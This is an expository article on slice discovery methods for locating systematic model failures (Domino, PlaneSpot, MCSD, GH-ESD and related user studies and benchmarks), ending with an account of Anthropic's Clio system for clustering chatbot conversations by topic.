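Domino, published in 2022, changed both the embedding and the clustering. It first embeds the inputs with a cross-modal model, which places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For chest X-rays and brain recordings, they trained models on that data and the doctors' reports.

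The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates what each group looks like. In Domino, each slice $S_j$ has a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, a kind of bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread. It also has a distribution over true labels and another over the classifier's predictions. For example, a slice might consist of 95% cars, while the classifier predicts "car" for only 20% of it. The fitting procedure maximises the log-likelihood

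$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. $P(S_j)$ is the slice's share of the data, and $\phi$ stands for all the quantities to estimate. The algorithm alternates between two calculations. It estimates how likely each example is to belong to each slice, then uses those estimates to update the slices' centres, spreads and distributions.

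The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier misses a car in a photograph, and the photograph could belong to either of two slices made up of cars. The classifier misses 5% of the cars in slice A and 80% of those in slice B. Based on the photograph's embedding and the slices' sizes alone, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. At $\gamma = 0$, those are the final odds. At $\gamma = 1$, the missed prediction, which is 16 times as likely in B, cuts the odds to about 62 to 1. At $\gamma = 10$, the value in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments, the factor becomes $16^{10}$, and the odds are about a billion to one in favour of B.

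A very large $\gamma$ therefore makes Domino cluster the mistakes separately from the correct answers. A slice made up entirely of missed car interiors shows that the classifier misses some interiors, but not how often. To work out the failure rate, an engineer would have to collect other photographs of car interiors, including those the classifier recognised.

In the experiments, Domino fitted 25 slices and returned those with the largest gaps between the distributions of labels and predictions. This ranking could miss a slice whose errors cancel out. If half of a slice's images show cars and the classifier gets every image wrong, it still predicts "car" half the time, so the two distributions match. To avoid such mixtures, Domino starts each slice with examples that share a true label and a prediction, such as false positives.

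The third step gives each slice a description. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding $z_t$ best matches the difference:

$$\arg\max_t\ z_t \cdot \left(\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}\right)$$

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of car interiors might be "a photo of a car". The phrases come from a prepared list. For one collection of photographs, each phrase on the list was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia.

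In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues apply all three steps to a widely used image classifier that made 155 mistakes when detecting cars in 50,000 photographs. Domino's slices included car interiors, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles, and one slice whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such descriptions come from an outside model with no connection to the classifier's decision process, so a phrase may correctly name something the images share without naming what caused the errors. Their method works on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then use them to predict the class. It clusters the misclassified examples by their concept predictions. This ties the explanation to the classifier's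 own calculation, but it requires a classifier of this type and examples labeled with the correct concepts.

### How often Domino finds a planted slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained classifier and one or more slices on which they had arranged for it to do badly. They planted slices of three types:

- Rare slices are subclasses that make up only 1% to 10% of their class in the training data.
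- Correlation slices break a pattern that the classifier learned. In one example, people with neckties usually also wore glasses, so the classifier wrongly reported neckties on about half of the people who wore glasses but no tie.
- Noisy-label slices are subclasses in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. A method can score perfectly by finding ten members of the planted slice, even if it misses the rest.

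Domino did best in the comparison but identified only 36% of the slices known to exist, and it did worse when the planted effect was weak. According to the paper's introduction, earlier methods identified no more than 23%. The abstract gives Domino's lead as 12 percentage points, which implies 24%, but the difference may be due to rounding.

For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than those from a general-purpose image model, but both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points in precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices. This fits Sohoni and colleagues' reasoning, because a classifier that relies on glasses to detect neckties has to represent glasses in its features.

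Domino described slices well given how many phrases it had to choose from. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices. The abstract summarises this as 35%. The name was among the top ten phrases for roughly half of the slices of each type.

With the same CLIP embeddings, Domino's mixture model more than doubled the precision of the next-best method on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that uses no embeddings and just returns the cells of the confusion matrix. The necktie example suggests why. If most people wrongly classified as wearing a necktie are wearing glasses, the false positives already nearly match the slice. Correlation slices made up 520 of the 984 photograph settings, so the confusion matrix would have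 been the better choice for more than half of them.

None of the 1,235 settings used text, and 984 of them used ordinary photographs, the kind of data for which CLIP works best.

### Two dimensions, then a graph

Before settling on the mixture model, Eyuboglu and colleagues tried appending each example's loss to its embedding and clustering the result. This often failed, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds. PlaneSpot, introduced by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoids the problem by shrinking the embedding first. It reduces the classifier's own features for one class to two numbers with a technique that biologists use to map cell types. It then adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by an adjustable weight, and fits an ordinary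 Gaussian mixture to all three.

PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large ones. In the previous section's example of a million requests, a group of 1,000 that fails half the time would score $0.5 \times 500 = 250$. A cluster of 200,000 ordinary requests that fails 5% of the time would score $0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$ and rank higher.

Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on real photographs so that each would fail on up to three known groups of images. On average, PlaneSpot found 48% of the groups, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%. PlaneSpot also came first on SpotCheck, their test with synthetic images.

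The order was different when Yu and colleagues ran the same methods on 886 of Domino's settings in January 2025. Their own method, MCSD, builds a graph in which each example is linked to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space such as CLIP's. The coherence of a slice, which they call manifold compactness, is the average number of links from a member to other members:

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

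Here $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Earlier methods relied on clustering to produce coherent slices, whereas MCSD includes coherence in what it maximises. It gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

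The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards links between the chosen examples, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The slice can contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. An isolated mislabelled review, like those at the top of d'Eon and colleagues' list, adds little to the second sum because few of its neighbours are in the slice.

| Precision-at-10 | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
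|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot ranked first in its creators' tests but last in these. The two benchmarks planted and scored failures differently, so a method's rank on one doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on a new dataset.

Like Spotlight, MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works on models that aren't classifiers. It found a slice of photographs taken at night when applied to a system that locates pedestrians in driving scenes. Yu and colleagues also tried it on a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. The classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice. To describe the slice, they gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from all the toxic comments. They concluded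 from its answer and their own reading that the classifier tends to miss toxic comments that also defend minority groups. This is plausible, but they did not test it on new comments.

### From clusters to written hypotheses

GH-ESD, released by Zhang and colleagues at Apple in December 2025, looks for slices in object detection and starts from sentences instead of clusters. A photograph may contain several objects, and the detector may miss only one. Clustering similar photographs also works poorly for failures such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which depend on how two objects relate.

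The sentences come from two sources. A language model lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", from a short description of the task. Separately, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, captions objects in a sample of the data, and a language model turns recurring details in the captions into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1.

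GH-ESD tests a hypothesis by checking whether errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects that score above 0.5 by score and fits a straight line within each of many small windows along the list. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, while "very distant cars" did not. Chance alone could produce a steep line, since the method takes the steepest of many and a window may contain as few as five objects. However, a stricter test based on rank correlation gave almost the same accuracy.

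Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with 21 slices, which three researchers defined after studying detectors' mistakes. On this benchmark, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags objects with attributes and searches combinations of tags. On NICO++, an image-classification benchmark, GH-ESD scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27.

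Hypotheses based only on the task description reached 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from the data reached 0.21. This comparison is more relevant to failures that nobody anticipated, because it shows that most of the method's success came from difficulties a language model could guess without seeing any images. The benchmark may have favoured such guesses, because it contained only failures that three experts had put into words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

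### What is left without labels

Now suppose an operator runs Domino on chatbot traffic, where nobody has marked the replies. With no labels to use, the operator sets $\gamma$ to 0. Anything raised to the power of zero is 1, so the label and prediction terms drop out of the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)$$

This is an ordinary Gaussian mixture over the inputs. It would produce the same clusters whether the replies were all perfect or all useless. On chatbot traffic, the clusters would be topics and types of task, such as tax questions or cover letters. They help show what people ask, which is the purpose of Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping real conversations by topic, but they don't show where the model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a small $\gamma$ tends to give coherent slices, "though they may not be underperforming".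 Domino's ranking step also stops working, because it needs labels to compare with the predictions.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, make the same point about text classifiers, writing that clustering inputs alone "groups semantically similar examples but ignores model behavior". They join each text's embedding to the classifier's predicted probabilities before clustering. In their experiments, worst-group accuracy was 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than with GEORGE. Their method also generates new training examples, so the clustering may not account for the whole gain.

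The other methods depend on labels or errors too:

| Method | What it needs besides embeddings | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | True classes | Clusters of all the inputs together |
| Spotlight | A loss for each example | Nothing, because every region scores the same |
| Domino | True classes and predictions | Clusters of similar inputs |
| PlaneSpot | True classes and the model's confidence in them | Unranked clusters of similar inputs |
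| MCSD | A loss for each example | The inputs with the most links to one another |
| GH-ESD | Errors marked on each object | A list of untested hypotheses |

If MCSD were run on a chat log without losses, it might return thousands of requests built from the same template, because they would be one another's nearest neighbours.

Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies that a classifier's own features separate its right answers from its wrong ones, provided that one set of features determines the answer. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, which writes its reply a piece at a time and can reply differently to the same request. An operator who runs the chatbot could still record its features, but no single set determines the reply. D'Eon and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a model that answers questions by marking a passage in an article. The model produced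 an output for every word, so they had to choose a single vector to represent each example. Spotlight picked out the two topics with the highest loss, "packet switching" and "civil disobedience", but found little structure beyond that.

Even with graded replies, Domino would need a change to handle free text. Its label and prediction terms assume a fixed list of classes. Almost every chatbot reply is different, so a distribution over replies would give each one about the same tiny probability. An operator could replace both terms with a single failure flag $f_i$, which is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one:

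$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(f_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The operator could then rank the slices by their rate of flagged replies. Spotlight and MCSD could use the flag as the loss without any change. A flag with several values, such as "refused", "cut off" and "wrong language", would recover some of the benefit Domino gets from distinguishing false positives from false negatives.

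Once an operator has a set of failures, sorting them into slices may take little human effort. In an experiment with toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. For several slices, the algorithm reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available slice labels.

The flag doesn't have to be very accurate. If it catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly marks 5% of good ones, a group that fails half the time would still stand out, with 32.5% of its replies flagged compared with 7.75% for traffic that fails 5% of the time. But the flag can mislead if its mistakes are concentrated in one group. If it comes from a judge model that is poor at Finnish and marks 40% of good Finnish replies as failures, about 41% of Finnish replies would be flagged even if the chatbot handles Finnish as well as any other language.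 Domino would then rank Finnish above the group that fails half the time.

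## Whether the slices found are real

Even with perfect labels, a slice discovery method only returns a set of examples. Someone still has to describe the failure they share, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza", and check whether the model does worse on other photographs of broccoli on pizza. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people's descriptions pass this check, which most earlier papers had skipped.

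### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues trained a small model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and studied its naturally occurring errors on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each of these five objects, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students each described 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was described by three students, which gave 180 hypotheses.

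A participant saw 20 photographs from a slice, with the model's misses outlined in red, then described a single group on which the model seemed to do badly and marked the photographs that fitted. To test this hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP, the image-text model that Domino relies on, to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing the model's error rate on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. The researchers dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

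Of these, 51% were correct. The table shows the results by method, along with two other ways of checking that the researchers tried.

| Source of the slices | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, same comparison but a different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

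In the main check, only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Participants who saw PlaneSpot's slices were right about half the time.

The methods ranked in the same order in all three checks, but the percentages changed a lot. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views as the most typical. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A group with 60% accuracy would therefore count as a failing slice in the main check but as slightly better than average in the next. The search used for the last column looks for photographs that match the description better than they match the object's name alone, and it tends to find harder ones.

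Domino's lead may also be somewhat inflated. The photographs used for checking came from the same test set as the slices, so they could include some that the participant had already seen. This overlap is more likely for Domino than for PlaneSpot because the researchers searched with CLIP, which Domino also uses to group photographs.

Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 photographs as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But this measure of coherence did not predict whether the description was correct. Its rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with correctness. When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods.

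People also interpret the same slice differently. All three viewers gave matching descriptions for only 25% of the slices, including the broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%. The matching was lenient, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought they were.

### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

Suppose a model misses the stop sign in 10% of 2,000 photographs, and 200 of the photographs show snow. If snow makes no difference, the model still misses the sign in about 20 of the snowy photographs. A method that looks for clusters of errors can present those 20 as a slice. A viewer who sees only these failures, and not the 180 snowy photographs the model got right, concludes that the model does badly in snow.

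The viewer needs the error rate among snowy photographs, but the slice only shows that some errors are snowy. The two are related by

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{snow}) = P(\text{error}) \times \frac{P(\text{snow} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{snow})}$$

In this example, snow appears in 10% of the errors and in 10% of all photographs, so the fraction is 1 and the error rate in snow is 10%, the same as the overall rate. If 60 of the 200 errors had been in snowy photographs, the fraction would be 3 and the error rate in snow would be 30%. The screen could show the same 20 photographs in both cases.

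Plumb and colleagues illustrate the same problem using a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this problem is why coherence was such a poor guide. The 20 snowy failures are perfectly coherent, and making a slice more uniform does not restore the successes that were left out.

A slice can also point to a real failure but suggest the wrong boundary. Plumb and colleagues give an example from Domino's tests, in which the classifier did badly on people with brown hair but the slice showed women with brown hair. A viewer might wrongly conclude that gender was the problem.

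A slice can be tested by choosing new examples from its description alone and then checking how the model does on them. Earlier research had suggested that an image classifier recognised the tench, a fish, partly by the hands holding it, so it might fail on tench that nobody was holding. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 photographs each of tench in people's hands, in nets and underwater from Google Images. The classifier recognised all 40 of the tench in hands and 39 of those in nets, so the absence of hands was not the problem. It recognised 35 of those underwater, which may be the real weakness, although five misses in 40 is weak evidence.

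Selection bias can easily return when someone adjusts a slice after seeing its errors. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring slices, describes an expert who searched for cars in snow and adjusted a slider so that the group included five false alarms and eight missed cars. The precision and recall reported for that group imply that it contained only three correct detections. If the expert sets the slider by looking at the errors, a high error rate in the group can't confirm that snow is to blame.

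### Planted failures

The user study shows how often a reported slice is misleading, but not how many real slices the methods miss, since nobody has a full list of a real model's failures. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to create classifiers with known failures. It generates simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains each classifier to detect whether a square is present. For each classifier, the researchers mislabeled every training image in one to three chosen groups, which they call blindspots, such as "orange striped squares with text on a speckled background". The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

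A group counted towards a blindspot only if at least 80% of its images came from that blindspot. A method got credit for finding the blindspot only if the groups that counted together covered at least 80% of the blindspot's images. The table gives averages over 100 classifiers, alongside results from the experiment on real photographs described earlier. Barlow is an older method that uses a decision tree.

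| Method | Blindspots found, artificial images | Returned groups that matched no blindspot | Blindspots found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All the methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a classifier had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Plumb and colleagues inspected ten cases where PlaneSpot had merged blindspots. In eight, the blindspots were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map, so the clustering caused the merging, not the embedding. Blindspots defined by more features are rarer, and they were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All the methods did poorly when a blindspot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

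Domino's results also depended on its settings. In the tuning trials, it found 48% of the blindspots when the weight $\gamma$ on labels and predictions was 5, and 72% when $\gamma$ was 10. Someone looking for unknown failures can't tune the method this way, because they have no list of true blindspots to score against.

SpotCheck hardly tests for the selection effect, because its classifiers make almost no errors outside the blindspots and so leave few ordinary mistakes that could form a misleading slice. The low share of false groups is therefore less reassuring than it looks next to the user study, in which about half the hypotheses were wrong. Milder failures were hard to plant. When the researchers flipped only 30% of the labels in the chosen groups, the intended blindspots appeared in just 5 of 50 classifiers.

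For the experiment on real photographs, Plumb and colleagues planted groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Of 90 classifiers, 65 learned all their intended blindspots. The methods found far fewer of these, even though the researchers lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The main patterns carried over, and blindspots were still harder to find when there were more of them or when they were narrower. The researchers could not test the effect of an object's texture, because the dataset's labels don't record it. They also could not count false groups, because a classifier trained on real photographs has failures that nobody planted.

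The ranking of the methods carried over less well. Spotlight beat Domino on the artificial images and lost to it on the photographs. Part of the reason is that Domino uses CLIP, which suits photographs better than drawings of shapes. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own features, Domino's score on the artificial images rose from 64% to 80%.

### Slices as leads

One could reply that a slice only has to be a lead to investigate. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, separate forming a hypothesis about a failure from validating it on more data, so a wrong hypothesis does little harm if the second step rules it out. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues that when safety is at stake, some false alarms are acceptable in order to catch every weak slice.

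By that standard, Domino did well. At the rates in the main check, an engineer would have to test about 10 hypotheses based on Domino's slices to confirm seven real failures, compared with about 20 hypotheses based on random errors.

This reply holds only if someone does the testing. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that responds to a slice like the one above by delaying a self-driving car in snowy regions or spending money on collecting snowy photographs. If snow isn't the problem, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the new photographs could make the model worse elsewhere. They suggest that tools should search for examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. One participant had asked for other photographs from the dataset to check how good the description was.

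GH-ESD, Apple's method that starts from written hypotheses, does some of this automatically. It scores the objects the detector got right as well as those it got wrong, so successes count against a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues report that the method could not establish whether "cars occluded severely by trees" was a real slice because there were too few examples.

Testing the slices a method finds also does not reveal failures outside those slices. On real photographs, even the best method missed more than half of the planted failures.

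The user study and SpotCheck predate 2025 and concern small image classifiers, so their percentages may not hold for chatbots. The selection effect would still apply, because it depends only on which examples people see. Later user studies have added little evidence about whether the slices are correct. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but nobody tested whether the slices they liked described real failures.

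### Checking a hypothesis about conversations

Suppose a slice suggests that a chatbot drops the last rows of tables that users paste in. To check this, an analyst first needs a rule for which conversations belong to the slice, and the rule must not mention the failure. The rule could be "the user pastes a table of at least 30 rows", but not "the reply is missing rows", which would select only failures. Writing such rules takes care even for photographs. Johnson and colleagues decided that "people feeding a giraffe" required a person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

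The analyst then has to find new conversations that fit the slice's description. Keyword search does this poorly. When Yang, Hong and colleagues searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews about location. Their system, SemSlicer, uses a language model to check whether each text fits the description. They estimate this costs $0.26 to $9.56 for 6,000 online comments, compared with $432 for human annotators.

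SemSlicer's best version reached an average F1 score of 76% on 26 groups whose true members were known, but it scored much lower on some rare groups. For comments that mention men, which made up 2.5% of one dataset, no version scored above 33%. The selections still revealed all seven groups on which the tested classifier did significantly worse, with one false alarm.

Such mistakes matter more as the group gets smaller. Say a group makes up 1% of traffic and fails half the time, while everything else fails 5% of the time. If the language model finds every member but also wrongly accepts 1% of other conversations, about half of its selection will be outsiders. The measured failure rate would be about 28% instead of 50%, which is still well above 5%. A group that really failed 10% of the time would be measured at about 7.5%, which is much harder to tell from 5%.

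Some properties are also harder to recognise than others. In the study of toxic comments that asked annotators to confirm slice membership, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could learn to spot comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labelled examples. For comments defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad", the classifier barely improved with fewer than 1,000 examples.

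The analyst should grade a random sample of the conversations that fit the slice's description, and a sample of other conversations from the same period. With 40 of each, a slice that fails 30% of the time would produce about 12 bad replies, compared with about two if the other conversations fail 5% of the time. Sending each request to the model several times also helps, because its replies vary.

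*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to real chatbot traffic than SpotCheck. Its method has a language model describe the skill that each request calls for, groups similar skills into a tree, and looks for branches with low scores. To test it, the researchers chose ten weaknesses and generated artificial scores for WildChat conversations, with lower scores for requests that involved one of them. EvalTree recovered the weaknesses better than the two methods it was compared with, for most lengths of the list returned. However, the weaknesses existed only in the scores, so the test did not depend on anyone grading replies correctly.

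Zeng and colleagues also used real scores, based on which of two small models gave the preferred reply. The branches that EvalTree marked as weak generally also scored low on conversations held back from the search and on two other collections of conversations. Most work on image slices lacked this kind of check on fresh data. However, EvalTree does not correct for the number of branches it tests.

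A slice can pass this check and still not be a failure of the model. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies, EvalTree found a group of requests about sensitive topics on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. More votes of the same kind would probably have confirmed the slice. To find out whether GPT-4's replies were really worse, someone would have to grade them by a standard other than the voters' preferences.

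## Clustering real conversations by topic

An operator without grades or votes can still sort conversations by what people asked for, as Anthropic does for its Claude models with a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio* and say they designed it to help analysts find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks the company hadn't anticipated. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on the first studies by outside researchers using it.

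### From conversations to a map

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and extracts facets from each one. A facet is a single attribute, such as the topic, the language or the number of turns. An ordinary program can count turns, but for most facets a small language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. To find the topic, Tamkin and colleagues asked it, "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details.

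An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means divides the answers into clusters. If $z_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster, k-means tries to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Tamkin and colleagues use more clusters for larger datasets, sometimes many thousands. They keep the exact numbers secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed. Their cost estimate assumes 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations.

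A larger model names each cluster. It reads 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 answers outside it closest to its centre, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

Thousands of titles are too many to browse, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40 and asks a model to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to one of those that remain, and renames each category to fit what it now contains. Clio repeats this until few enough categories are left. The number shrinks by about the same factor at each level:

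$$\frac{n_{l}}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$, and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

For example, one WildChat user wanted a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster of social media captions, then under social media content in general, and finally under digital marketing.

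Analysts see the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by any other facet, such as language, number of turns or the share of requests that Claude refused, and see how a cluster's makeup changes over time.

### What the accuracy figures cover

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered them without seeing the topics, and a model then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered harmful subjects.

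The researchers also checked the separate steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into broad topics. The 94% figure is weaker evidence about small clusters, because a conversation in the wrong cluster still counted as correct if that cluster fell under the right one of the 20 topics. It also doesn't measure how well Clio finds failures. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for facets that judge how the model behaved, because the original tests covered only topics.

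### What Clio has found

The best-documented findings from Clio are cases of abuse. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same subject. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a group of automated accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Simple text matching would have missed some of these cases because the wording varied.

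This method works well for detecting coordinated abuse, because accounts under common control tend to send similar requests and their conversations form a cluster. People affected by a fault in the model may ask for unrelated things, so their conversations may not cluster.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it thought unexpected problems were likely. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so, and used the results to improve safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US general election in November 2024, a model selected conversations related to US politics or voting for Clio to analyze. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its policies forbid, such as writing campaign material. In both cases, staff knew which conversations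 to examine but not what they would find. They were looking for misuse and unexpected harms, and Tamkin and colleagues do not report that either search revealed a drop in the quality of replies.

Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns that occur across many conversations. They add that it can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that its results are leads for further investigation.

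Rarity is less of an obstacle once someone has defined the behaviour to look for. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might severely undermine a user's independent judgment. It found them in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

### The same steps without an error term

Clio's steps are much like those of the slice discovery method Domino:

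| Step | Domino | Clio |
|---|---|---|
| What it embeds | The input | A short summary of the conversation |
| How it groups | Mixture model using embeddings, true labels and predictions | K-means using embeddings alone |
| What it ranks first | Groups whose labels and predictions differ most | Nothing; analysts sort by size or another facet |
| How it names groups | Best-matching phrase from a prepared list | A title and description written by a model |

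K-means minimises a sum with no error term, so Clio forms clusters without using errors, as Domino does when its weight $\gamma$ is set to zero. Colouring the map by refusal rate adds an error signal, but only for refusals and only after the clusters have formed.

Summaries also leave out details that may explain a failure. In the earlier example, a chatbot drops the last rows of long tables. Clio might summarise one affected conversation as a request to analyse sales figures and another as a request to plan a wedding. If neither summary mentions a table, the clustering can't group the two conversations together.

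Comparing two separate Clio runs, one from before an update and one from after, is also a risky way to look for a regression. According to Anthropic's appendix, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a cluster may appear or vanish even if the traffic hasn't changed. Clustering both periods together and then comparing them within each cluster is safer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and took part in the 2026 pilot, had a suitable sample of about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from before and after a model release. METR aimed to estimate how much time each model saved.

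### A fault spread across topics

Take 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters of 100, and a fault that spoils 200 of them. To make things easier for the operator, assume that a perfect flag marks every bad reply. Another 5% of replies are bad for unrelated reasons. What the operator sees depends on how many topics share the 200 conversations:

| Topics affected | Faulty conversations in each | Failure rate in those topics | Unaffected clusters that look as bad by chance |
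|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100% | None |
| 20 | 10 | 14.5% | Probably none |
| 40 | 5 | 9.75% | About 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5.19% | No clusters are unaffected |

If the fault is confined to two topics, the map shows two clusters in which every reply is bad. If it is spread over 40, the affected clusters are hard to tell from the 27 or so others that happen to contain ten or more bad replies. If it is spread over all 1,000, about four clusters in five contain none of the 200 affected conversations, and the average failure rate rises by only 0.19 percentage points. More data would not fix this by itself, because ten times as many conversations in ten times as many clusters would still average 0.2 affected conversations per cluster.

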